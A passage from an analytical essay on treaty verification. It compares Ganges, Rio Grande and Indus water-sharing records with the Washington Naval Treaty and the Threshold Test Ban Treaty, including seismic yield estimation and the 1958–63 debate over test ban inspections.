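Researchers who compare the flow records with the treaty reach different conclusions, partly because they use different gauges and standards. Thomas (2017), in *The Ganges water treaty*, used the releases at Farakka and found that India broadly keeps the treaty but takes extra water in the driest weeks, when people in south-western Bangladesh need it most.

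Thomas reports in Dialogue Earth's *Is India sharing the Ganga's water fairly?* that India releases more than it has to, on average, over the whole dry season. But between 2008 and 2017 it failed to release Bangladesh's full guaranteed amount in 17 of 30 periods, and in eight of those Bangladesh went short by 12 to 38 per cent. Thomas counts only these eight as breaches because she thinks the treaty allows India a 10 per cent margin. Without that margin, all 17 would be breaches. Her reading is open to question, because the treaty mentions 90 per cent of Bangladesh's share as the minimum India must release if the two governments review the treaty and cannot agree on changes.

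Lad and Jaybhaye (2024), in *India and the Ganga Waters Treaty*, studied the flows at Farakka from 2012 to 2021 and concluded that the two countries shared them according to the formula. Their conclusion differs from Thomas's, although the years overlap. This may be because an equal split satisfies the general rule but not the guarantee. If 60,000 cusecs arrive during Bangladesh's turn and India releases 30,000, the release complies with the equal-share rule but falls 14 per cent short of the guarantee.

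Other sources rely on measurements at Hardinge Bridge. *Ganges water treaty* (2012), an opinion article on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, found that Bangladesh received less than its share there in 15 of 60 periods over four years: three of the fifteen periods in each of 2008, 2009 and 2011, and six in 2010. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *A critical review of the Ganges Water Sharing arrangement*, found that Bangladesh received less than its guaranteed share 65 per cent of the time from 1997 to 2016.

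The flow at Hardinge Bridge can differ from what India released, because water joins and leaves the river on the way. In four-fifths of the period they studied, Lad and Jaybhaye found more water at the bridge than India had released. The economist Nilanjan Ghosh puts the usual excess at 20 to 25 per cent or more in National Herald's *A river that binds and divides two neighbours*. The article mentions groundwater and a side channel as possible causes. With a gain of 20 per cent, India could release 30,000 cusecs when it owed 35,000, and the flow measured at the bridge would still be 36,000.

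A low reading at the bridge does not prove a breach. Tamang, in *Revisiting India*, points out that withdrawals along the way, changes in the river bed and measurement problems can all cause low readings. The Daily Star reported that during one season of low readings, a Bangladeshi official who did not know the cause planned to ask at the next joint meeting whether India was diverting water.

### Water that never reaches the gauge

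The largest gap is upstream, because the formula divides only the water that reaches Farakka. Water that Indian farmers and cities take before then does not count against India's share. Suppose that 80,000 cusecs would have reached Farakka without upstream withdrawals, and each country would have received 40,000. If users upstream take 20,000, the gauge reads 60,000 and, with no guarantee in force, each country gets 30,000. The joint teams would correctly record full compliance, even though India has 50,000 in all and Bangladesh receives a quarter less than it would have.

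The treaty commits India to make "every effort" to protect the flow at Farakka at its historical average, but nobody can verify effort from a gauge at the bottom of the Indian stretch. In 1997 officials attributed the reduced flow to low rainfall in Nepal, poor snowmelt and withdrawals by Indian states. Himal named withdrawals as the most likely cause, because rainfall and snowmelt had been about average. Indian reports and data could have confirmed this, but India treated them as state secrets.

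Indian politicians knew about the problem when the treaty was signed. In Hindustan Times' *India and Bangladesh need a new Ganga water-sharing treaty*, the Indian river expert Uttam Kumar Sinha recalls a Congress leader's warning that two upstream states, Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, controlled West Bengal's water. Thirty years later, in May 2026, Bangladeshi officials at technical talks in Kolkata asked for a formula based on more than the flow at Farakka. According to the Daily Observer, they complained that measuring at the barrage misses the canals and irrigation systems above it. Sinha thinks India should share timely data on the upstream flow and Bangladesh should supply data from its own stretch in return.

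Upstream use has also made the baseline misleading. In *The Ganges water-sharing treaty*, Mirza (2002) notes that the baseline averages flows from before and after the barrage opened, although dry-season flows have declined since 1975. The averages therefore overstate how much water the river now tends to bring. By Mirza's count, the sharing arrangement failed in two of its first five years.

India does not have to deliver the 1949–88 quantities, because the formula divides the actual flow and the treaty calls the schedule based on old averages "indicative". But both sides base their expectations on the schedule. They can use the same joint records and still disagree, because a Bangladeshi farmer who compares this year's water with the schedule will see a shortage, while an Indian engineer who compares the release with the formula may find that India delivered everything it owed.

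### The guarantee Bangladesh wants back

The 1977 agreement guaranteed Bangladesh at least 80 per cent of its scheduled share in each period, however little water arrived. Deb reports in *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry* that Bangladesh wants a similar guarantee in the next treaty. Indian officials answer that a fixed minimum could be impossible to meet in a very dry year, especially as the upstream states need more water.

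The present schedule gives Bangladesh 29,688 cusecs in the last days of March. Giving it 80 per cent of that, about 23,750, would have left India 22,250 of the 46,000 cusecs in the river in 1997, close to an equal split. If only 30,000 had arrived, India would have kept just 6,250. In Outlook India's *The Uncertain Future Of India-Bangladesh Water Sharing Treaty*, Sinha proposes a middle course in which the assurance depends on the water available and the governments agree on a formula for sharing shortages. This would at least give them a rule, which they lacked in 1997.

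Rahman and colleagues would drop guaranteed minimums. They argue that guaranteeing 35,000 cusecs to each country in alternate periods causes frequent spells of very low flow, because one country's guarantee comes out of the other's water. If the river holds steady at 60,000 cusecs, Bangladesh gets 35,000 in one period and 25,000 in the next. Its average is still 30,000, as it would be under equal shares, but a rice crop may not survive the low-flow periods.

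### Ten days a season, thirty years a treaty

The treaty expires on 12 December 2026 and renews only if both governments consent. Eight days before, ETV Bharat's *Ganga Water Treaty Renewal* (2026) reported that talks had not begun and that nobody knew whether there would be an interim arrangement. Bangladesh's water minister said he had written to India twice. India's foreign ministry kept referring to the Joint Rivers Commission, a standing body for all the shared rivers, which had not discussed renewal at its latest meeting. Outlook India cites unnamed people who say Delhi wants the treaty to lapse.

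Several of the objections come from inside India. West Bengal wants more water for farms, drinking and the port at Kolkata. Politicians in Bihar blame the barrage for silt and floods. The Janata Dal (United), a party in India's governing coalition, wants the treaty to lapse so that India can negotiate a new one based on Bihar's needs up to 2050.

Joint measurement continued to the end. In late November the joint committee held its 91st meeting and finished its report on the 2026 season, according to NDTV, but renewal was not on the agenda. Two governments can evidently cooperate on recording a river's flow without agreeing on what to do with the water.

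Nothing changes at the barrage on 12 December, because the last sharing season ended in May. The next dry season starts on 1 January 2027. If the governments have not reached an agreement by then, India will have no fixed share to release, though Bangladesh will keep the vaguer rights that international law gives to downstream states. Bangladesh will also lose its treaty right to station engineers at Farakka. It could still measure the flow at Hardinge Bridge, but it could no longer directly observe how much water India was sending down the canal.

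### A known debt on the Rio Grande

The United States and Mexico set up a joint boundary commission in 1889. In 1894 Mexico complained that American irrigation was drying up the Rio Grande, and the US Secretary of State replied that drought might be to blame. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Rivers*, describe how the two governments asked the commission to examine the facts. Its recommendations guided a 1906 treaty, so joint fact-finding came before the quota, under which the United States delivers 60,000 acre-feet (about 74 million cubic metres) of water a year.

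A second treaty, in 1944, required Mexico to deliver water as well, at least 350,000 acre-feet a year from its tributaries of the Rio Grande. This amount is averaged over five-year cycles, so Mexico owes at least 1.75 million acre-feet per cycle. The old commission's successor, which has a section from each country, keeps the water accounts.

Counting deliveries over five years gives Mexico room to cope with a dry year, but it also lets the shortfall grow before anyone can call it a breach. If Mexico delivered 150,000 acre-feet in each of the first four years, it would owe 1.15 million in the fifth. The United States would see the shortfall growing from the first year, but Mexico could answer any complaint by saying that the cycle was not over.

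Something like this happened in 2020, when Mexico neared the end of the cycle still owing more than 300,000 acre-feet, almost a year's worth. After its government announced that it would deliver the water, thousands of farmers seized a dam in northern Mexico and shut the valves to save the water for their orchards. The government sent the National Guard, and a protester died in the clashes. The farmers had reason to resist the delivery even if they accepted the figure. Criddle and Fox-Decent still consider the river a success for cooperation because the two governments kept the dispute from escalating, but they add that Mexico has since fallen further behind.

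The next cycle ended in October 2025 with Mexico more than 800,000 acre-feet short, or over 45 per cent of what it owed. In March of that year the United States had refused a Mexican request for a special delivery of Colorado River water to Tijuana, citing the shortfall. In December President Trump threatened a 5 per cent tariff on Mexican goods unless Mexico released 200,000 acre-feet by the end of the month. Within days the two governments announced that Mexico would release 202,000 acre-feet, no more than about a quarter of the debt, and left a plan for the rest to further talks.

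Mexico denied breaking the treaty, blaming drought and limits on how fast it could move the water. The treaty lets Mexico make up a deficit in the next cycle if an "extraordinary drought" caused it, but does not define the term. Pakistan's provincial accord likewise does not define shortage. In both cases, the parties can agree on how much water is missing and still disagree about whether anyone is at fault.

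Verification gave the United States a specific figure to demand, but the pressure on Mexico to meet it came from a tariff unrelated to the treaty. A weaker creditor with the same records might have received much less. Pressure also cannot secure deliveries when there is too little water. In a study summarised by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), Vianey Rueda and Andrew Gronewold simulated past deliveries under different river flows. They found that Mexico can meet its quota without disproportionate harm to its own communities only after long periods of above-average flow. More flexible deliveries improved compliance in their simulations and spread the losses between the two countries. The governments have adapted the treaty's Colorado River shares to drier conditions, but have not revised the Rio Grande quota.

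### An exchange that one side can stop

India and Pakistan chose a division of the Indus that needs less measuring. Their 1960 treaty gives India the basin's three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which India may use only in limited ways, so the two countries mostly do not have to split a flow by percentage. They still need to know what happens upstream. Hasan, Salar and colleagues explain in *When the law is unclear* that each country must send the other monthly records of the daily flow at all its observation sites and the daily withdrawals at the head of every canal. Either can ask for more data. A permanent commission, with a commissioner from each side, oversees the exchange.

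This covers more of the river system than the Ganges teams do, since it includes the canals, but each country reads its own gauges, so the figures are declared quantities. The treaty also allows them to arrive up to three months after the end of the month they describe, which is soon enough to build a record of past use but too late to warn a farmer about next week's water.

On 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no clause that allows one party to do this, but India stopped the regular exchange. When floods threatened that August, India sent warnings to Pakistan through its diplomats in Islamabad rather than through the commission, on what it called humanitarian grounds. Pakistan therefore received only the information India chose to send.

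Pakistan can keep measuring the rivers after they cross the border. As at Hardinge Bridge, those readings show how much water arrives but not why. Satellite images are another partial substitute, and Hasan and colleagues note that much of the imagery is free at a resolution of ten metres or coarser. But the images do not show how much water a reservoir holds, as at Kajaki, or how much flows through a canal.

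The record is mixed on whether governments can protect the data by keeping it separate from any quota. Turkey and Iraq set up a technical committee for the Tigris and Euphrates in 1980, and Syria joined in 1983. Hasan and colleagues report that its members exchanged a good deal of data over 16 meetings without any agreement on shares, but gave up in 1993. The American and Mexican commission has lasted since 1889, through two water treaties and several defaults. It also settles the position of the border and runs dams that both countries use, so neither government could leave over a water debt without losing other things it needs.

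## What happens when an arms limit is signed before it can be checked

Governments have accepted arms limits before they could measure each other's weapons precisely. Five naval powers limited the tonnage of their warships in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of their underground nuclear tests in 1974. A downstream country can measure the river water that reaches it, but warships and bombs stay with their owners, who usually want to keep the details secret.

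### Warships by weight

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's aircraft carriers and, separately, of its capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Each navy had to meet the capital-ship limit as it replaced old ships with new ones.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
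| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but a navy could build any number of them until some of the powers signed a further treaty in 1930.

A ship's weight depends on what is aboard, so the negotiators defined a "standard displacement": the weight of the ship fully manned and equipped for war, with ammunition, food and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out the fuel avoided penalising navies that had to cross oceans, but it also meant that the limit applied to a weight the ship hardly ever had at sea.

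An outsider can estimate a ship's weight from the volume of water its hull pushes aside, since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about a ton. Suppose a cruiser is 600 feet long and 60 feet wide at the waterline, sits 20 feet deep, and fills half of a box with those dimensions. It displaces 360,000 cubic feet of water, so it weighs about 10,300 tons. If it sat one foot deeper, it would weigh roughly 700 tons more. An observer on the quay who misjudges the depth by a foot, or does not know how much fuel is in the tanks, cannot tell a legal cruiser from one that is 7 per cent too heavy.

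The treaty provided for no inspectors. A government replacing a capital ship had to tell the others the new ship's standard displacement and main dimensions, and the others had to trust those figures.

Some of the declarations were false. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, which Downs and colleagues cite, was overweight, and so was the *Mogami* class, which Japan announced at 8,500 tons although the design came to about 9,500. British naval constructors doubted that anyone could put fifteen 6-inch guns on so light a ship, but they had no way to weigh one. In 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, and it went into the British dock at Gibraltar for repairs. The British examined its hull there and concluded that it was well over 10,000 tons. By then the treaty had only a few months left to run.

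Some discrepancies did not involve deception. The United States listed its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each, though they weighed about 36,000. It relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, though others could dispute whether the clause covered new carriers. Designers afraid of exceeding the limit could also end up well below it. The American cruiser *Pensacola* was about 900 tons lighter than the treaty allowed, and the navy could have used that weight for armour.

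Historians mostly attribute the end of the naval treaty system to Japan's open withdrawal. Japan wanted the right to a fleet as large as the American and British ones. It gave notice in December 1934, walked out of a London conference in January 1936, and was free of the limits at the end of that year. Some critics of the treaties put more weight on cheating and argue that the limits mainly held back the governments that obeyed them.

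The timing favours the first view, since the *Gorizia* reached Gibraltar about twenty months after Japan gave notice. Better measurements would not have kept Japan in the treaty, because its complaint was about the ratio. The signatories cared most about the number of battleships, which naval attachés could count without inspectors. The lack of inspections allowed individual cruisers to exceed the limit by perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. That excess was useful in a fight between two cruisers but mattered much less than Japan's decision to build without any limit.

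### A ceiling negotiated in five weeks

In the spring of 1974, an American delegation flew to Moscow for what Washington described as a few days of technical discussions on nuclear testing. Ifft, its deputy head, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that they stayed five weeks and produced a complete treaty. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were to meet that summer, and they wanted something else to sign because they could not agree on long-range missiles in time.

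The negotiators left the number blank for the two leaders to fill in. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace how the American figure rose. The director of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised this to 150 after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Officials thought foreign seismic stations could easily monitor any of the three. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 won because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. (Both worked for organisations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and they favoured a complete test ban.)

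The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed on 3 July 1974, but its limit of 150 kilotons did not apply until 31 March 1976. Both sides used the interval for large tests. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests and about a dozen American ones above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. Three of the Soviet tests were between 1.5 and 10 megatons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told the Senate that large tests just before the deadline had given the United States the data it needed for its next generation of warheads. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. Each side therefore had less to gain from breaking the limit once it applied.

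To check the limit, each government would rely on its national technical means, chiefly seismometers outside the other's territory. Both knew that these would give only rough estimates of yields. Exchanging geological data and past yields was meant to improve the estimates, but the exchange had to wait for ratification. Because even the people who build a bomb cannot predict its yield exactly, the negotiators agreed to treat "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" as a matter for consultation rather than as violations.

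Ratification had to wait for a second treaty, on nuclear explosions for digging canals and other civilian work. According to the U.S. Department of State's summary of the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976), a device for such work is essentially the same as a weapon, so without the second treaty a state could have tested large bombs as excavation tools. When that treaty was ready in 1976, support for both in Washington was weak. President Carter withdrew them from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban and his supporters feared that opponents would attach conditions to ratification that made such a ban impossible. President Reagan opposed further limits and wanted better checks before ratifying the existing limit.

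In the meantime, Ifft points out, the two governments had the limit but not the data exchange that everyone had considered essential for checking it.

### From a seismogram to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest, called P waves, pass through the body of the earth much as sound passes through air, and stations thousands of kilometres away can record them. Analysts convert each recording into a magnitude:

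m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, T is the length of one cycle of the wave, and C corrects for the distance. Averaging the results from many stations gives the magnitude of the explosion. A second formula relates this to the yield Y, in kilotons:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constant b is the rate at which magnitude rises with yield. If b is 0.75, doubling the yield adds about 0.23 to the magnitude. The constant a depends mostly on the rock. Under the Nevada test site, the upper mantle is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P wave. Under the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, the rock is old and cold and lets the wave through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal when tested in Kazakhstan.

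American analysts had worked out their formula from tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara, where the rock also absorbs strongly. To see what happens if they apply it to Kazakhstan, suppose a is 4.00 in Nevada and 4.35 in Kazakhstan, and b is 0.75 in both. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of

4.35 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 150 ≈ 5.98

An analyst who uses the Nevada value of a gets

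log₁₀ Y = (5.98 − 4.00)/0.75 ≈ 2.64, so Y ≈ 440 kilotons

The unrecognised difference of 0.35 multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a test exactly at the limit appears to be almost three times the limit. The values of a in this example are illustrative, but seismologists later estimated the real difference between the two sites at about 0.35.

More stations do not help, because they all receive waves that started in the same rock. Analysts need at least one explosion of known yield at the site to solve for *a*. The data exchange would have given them two in each test area.

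American scientists knew of the problem long before 1974. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield.

### Half a correction

In April 1976 the air force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the rock. But they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to make sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests.

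In the example above, applying half the correction would leave an error of 0.175, which multiplies the estimated yield by about 1.7. A 150-kiloton test would then appear to be about 257 kilotons. *nuclear test detection*, an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, reports that people who believed the Soviets were cheating estimated the largest Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. Applying only half the correction could by itself have produced the low end of that range.

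The advisers were cautious because too large a correction could hide a violation. If they had corrected by 0.35 when the true difference was only 0.20, they would have underestimated every Soviet yield by 37 per cent, and a test of nearly 240 kilotons would have looked legal. Without an explosion of known yield, they had to risk either underestimating or overestimating Soviet tests. They chose to risk overestimating, which was sensible for an intelligence agency trying not to miss a threat but a poor basis for accusing another government.

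From 1981 to 1990, successive administrations told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. In June 1988, the head of the US arms control agency said a violation was likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. The agency head was treating uncertainty about Soviet tests as evidence of a violation.

Officials also exaggerated how much room the uncertainty left for cheating. The government still put the accuracy of its seismic estimates at a factor of two, meaning that about 95 in 100 estimates should fall between half and double the true yield. A Pentagon witness warned that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of it being measured at 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such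 tests both being measured that low would be one in 1,600.

A smaller breach would have been harder to detect. With the same uncertainty, a 200-kiloton test would be measured at 150 kilotons or less about one time in five. If the uncertainty fell to a factor of 1.3, the chance would be about one in 60. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two because they thought a series of large tests would be detected and a single undetected test would bring little advantage. But this reasoning covers only random error. A government that doubted its value for the constant *a* could not be sure that any of its estimates were right.

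### The seismologists' answer

Surface waves offered a way around the missing data. They travel along the outside of the earth, so hot rock deep below a test site affects them much less than P waves. However, an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which changes the surface waves. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, Sykes and Cifuentes (1984) chose Kazakh tests that had released little or no such stress, calculated their yields from surface waves, and used those yields to calibrate the P waves from other tests at the site.

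They confirmed a large difference between the Soviet and American sites. After correcting for it, they found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. This contradicted the Heritage Foundation, which alleged Soviet violations that year. British government seismologists had also been estimating lower yields than the Americans. Ifft recalls that the dispute continued for years before people accepted that the British method was more accurate.

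American analysts used the yields to judge how powerful Soviet warheads were, as well as to judge compliance with the treaty. In 1987, Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that the usual estimates were too high and that keeping to the limit had restrained Soviet warhead development.

Combining several kinds of wave also reduces random error. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Two methods that each have a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. The government did not formally adopt such combinations, so officials kept quoting a factor of two to Congress.

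*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gave best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit for about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The office noted that if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates should come out higher. It found that all the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected if every test had been legal.

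The office also judged that seismic methods could become about as accurate as measurements taken beside the bomb, given calibration of the Soviet site and stations inside the country. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the study was flawed and should not be used to challenge the government's negotiating position. Van der Vink and Paine report that the committee asked for technical evidence but never received any.

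### Two explosions in 1988

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Engineers time how fast the cable shortens to calculate the speed of the shock wave, then estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration expected these estimates to be accurate to a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons at Soviet sites, in kinds of rock that Americans knew.

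CORRTEX needed calibration too. At a yield near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance from the bomb to the crushed end of the cable by one metre would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The analyst also had to know which few milliseconds of the recording to use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, a wide interval gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a narrower one, chosen from experience with that rock, gave 60. The method also cannot detect a secret test, because engineers have to drill the hole beforehand.

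Some officials saw this last limitation as an advantage. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that people in the government hoped long discussions of CORRTEX would slow the movement towards a complete ban. American conduct over seismic stations partly supports this account. The White House complained that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union, but it rejected a proposal from members of Congress to put 12 stations there, although Moscow seemed willing. A private American group had already arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the Kazakh site in 1986.

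Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, wanted a complete test ban but agreed to settle how to verify the old treaties first. In return, Reagan promised to negotiate step by step on limiting and eventually ending tests. To try out the verification methods, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an explosion at the American test site in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured one at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

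The Nevada test embarrassed the Americans. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured its yield at between 155 and 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Americans' preferred method had recorded an American violation. It said the distant Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. US officials insisted that the test was within the limit. The measurements were consistent with this, since with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 could come from any yield between about 125 and 212 kilotons. But the United States had refused to apply the same reasoning to Soviet tests.

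In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated the yield of the Kazakh explosion using calibration curves that seismologists had drawn up beforehand. They combined surface and P waves to get 113 kilotons, very close to the measurements made at the site. This was a fair test of the seismologists' earlier work, because nobody could have adjusted the old curves to fit the new explosion. But it was only one explosion, and the combined estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68 per cent level, or about 1.6 at the more usual 95 per cent, so the close match was partly luck.

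### The protocol and the Senate

George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The protocols required each state to give notice of all its tests, and the other side's verification rights increased with the planned yield.

| Planned yield | Rights of the other side |
| --- | --- |
| Above 35 kilotons | On-site inspection of the hole and the surrounding rock |
| Above 50 kilotons | Cable measurement beside the bomb, readings from three seismic stations in the testing country, or both; on-site inspection only if it does not use the cable |

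In each of the first five years, if a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, the other could use the cable on two of its largest tests below that yield. This gave both sides regular practice and more data for calibrating their seismometers.

The government conducting a test declares the planned yield itself, so it could announce 30 kilotons and explode 300, but distant seismometers would detect a difference that large. To avoid detection, it would have to muffle the explosion until it looked like about 35 kilotons. Before 1990, muffling it to 150 would have been enough. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) considered how the Soviets might muffle a 300-kiloton test. They would have to dig an enormous cavity in secret, which would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars,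 and they might still get caught.

The committee concluded that the United States could now monitor the limit well enough, though the Soviets could still test slightly above 150 kilotons without the Americans being certain of it. The committee considered rock samples and measurements beside the bomb most important, and thought that the seismic stations inside the Soviet Union might add little. It also warned that Soviet inspectors might spy during their visits, and wanted the president to delay putting the treaty into force until he had the people and money to guard against this.

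The committee could rule out any major Soviet violation in past tests. The pattern was consistent with full compliance or with a few slight breaches, for which the committee saw no clear military reason. It still thought that the government's inability to tell which was true had been reason enough to negotiate stricter checks. This finding weakens the accusations of the 1980s, but it does not show that the demand for better verification was a pretext.

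The Senate gave its consent unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, more than sixteen years after the signing. The inspection rights applied only to tests held at least 200 days after entry into force, from the end of June 1991. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The United States never used the protocol on a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had held its last one on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

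The protocol is still in force and has become part of a newer dispute. It defines an explosion as any release of nuclear energy from the container that holds the device. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes a 2020 State Department report on suspected Russian tests that released such energy. The report also raised concerns about Russia's duty to give notice of them. Such tests would be far too small to break the 150-kiloton limit. The United States can point to a rule in the treaty, but it is again accusing Russia of explosions that it cannot measure well.

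### Accusation and restraint

Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute over yields was largely needless. By 1974 the two governments had already agreed on an easy remedy, exchanging the yields of a few past tests. The United States did not obtain these until June 1988 because it had not sought ratification earlier. For years it accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, using estimates that its own advisers had deliberately left too high. Van der Vink and Paine also see a conflict of interest, since the agencies that judged whether a limit was verifiable opposed stricter limits.

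Others could describe the same years as a success for committing first. Between 1976 and 1990 the Soviet Union held about 278 underground explosions and the United States about 220, apparently with no large violation on either side. If the governments had waited for a method both had tested, they would have had no limit until at least 1988. Meanwhile, seismologists learned to correct for differences in rock and combine several types of seismic wave, and some put instruments near the Soviet test site.

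The limit's effect is harder to judge. The pace of large tests before 1976 is a poor guide to what would have followed, because both sides were hurrying to test before the deadline. The Livermore laboratory had the data it needed for the warheads it was planning, and van der Vink and Paine think more accurate missiles were already making very large warheads less important. Sykes, however, believed the limit held back Soviet designs. The limit may have stopped the laboratories from fully testing new large weapons while having little effect on those they had already tested. In that case, neither government gave up much by obeying it, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a treaty that governments keep without close checks.

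The evidence on Soviet conduct favours the more optimistic account. An unverified ceiling seems to have prevented large violations, which would have been fairly easy to see and risky to repeat. As with the overweight cruisers, poor measurement left room mainly for small ones. But the accusations still did harm, because they gave opponents of a complete test ban an argument that few members of Congress could judge for themselves. Those opponents probably gained more from the poor measurement than the Soviet weapons laboratories did.

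The two governments could have avoided much of this without delaying the limit if they had exchanged the calibration data when the limit took effect on 31 March 1976, instead of waiting for ratification. Sceptics could still have objected that the Soviets might lie about their yields, but seismologists could have checked the declared yields against surface waves and P waves, and a false figure would have had to fit both.

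## Whether demanding verification first prevents agreement

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. From the start, the Soviet delegates wanted to agree on the ban before discussing verification, and the Americans wanted the reverse. Schmalberger records that they settled the disagreement by changing the order of the agenda every two days. Almost five years later they still had no complete ban, and people who favour committing first can blame the American demand for inspections.

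The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, although none of them had the right to inspect the others. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. As far as anyone could tell, the unverified limit had held until then, but seismologists could not rule out small secret tests underground.

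### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers recorded many disturbances each year that could have been earthquakes or explosions, and the Americans wanted inspectors to visit some of the sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the usual American figure of 20 inspections a year came from the idea of sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified events on Soviet territory.

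The American negotiator Arthur Dean described the reasoning in a letter that the State Department has published as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). He wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed that their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. The Americans thought there might be 100, which would mean 20. The two sides therefore disagreed about the number of inspections partly because they disagreed about the number of earthquakes.

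The number of inspections the Americans asked for fell from 20 in 1961 to 12 in August 1962. That November, Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better detection might allow eight to ten. Kuznetsov offered two or three and rejected any fixed relation to the number of events. When Dean refused, Kuznetsov said there could be no agreement. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the same offer in a letter to President Kennedy, who replied that he was encouraged to see the principle of inspection accepted. By March 1963 the Americans were asking for seven.

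Kuznetsov later told the Geneva conference that Dean had proposed three. Dean denied it. His letter is one side's account, written more than three months after the conversation, so it is not conclusive. But if Khrushchev believed Kuznetsov, he may have thought that he was accepting an American offer and that the Americans had then asked for more.

Suppose there are 60 unidentified events in a year, including any secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. The table gives the chance that they visit at least one secret test.

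| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

In reality, inspectors would choose the most suspicious events, which would improve these odds, though they might visit the right place and find nothing. A government that needed five tests to develop a weapon would run a serious risk of being caught under either offer, and about twice the risk under the American one. Dean thought three inspections would in practice mean one. He argued that the United States would never want to be left without any, and that once it had used the first, there would always be a great debate about using the others.

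The two sides may have been closer than their public positions suggest. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. That would have left a gap of two or three a year. But they had not agreed on how. Kuznetsov had spoken of "invitational" inspections, and Dean could not tell whether the inspectors would have a right to go where they asked. Whether the host can refuse a visit may matter more than how many visits are allowed.

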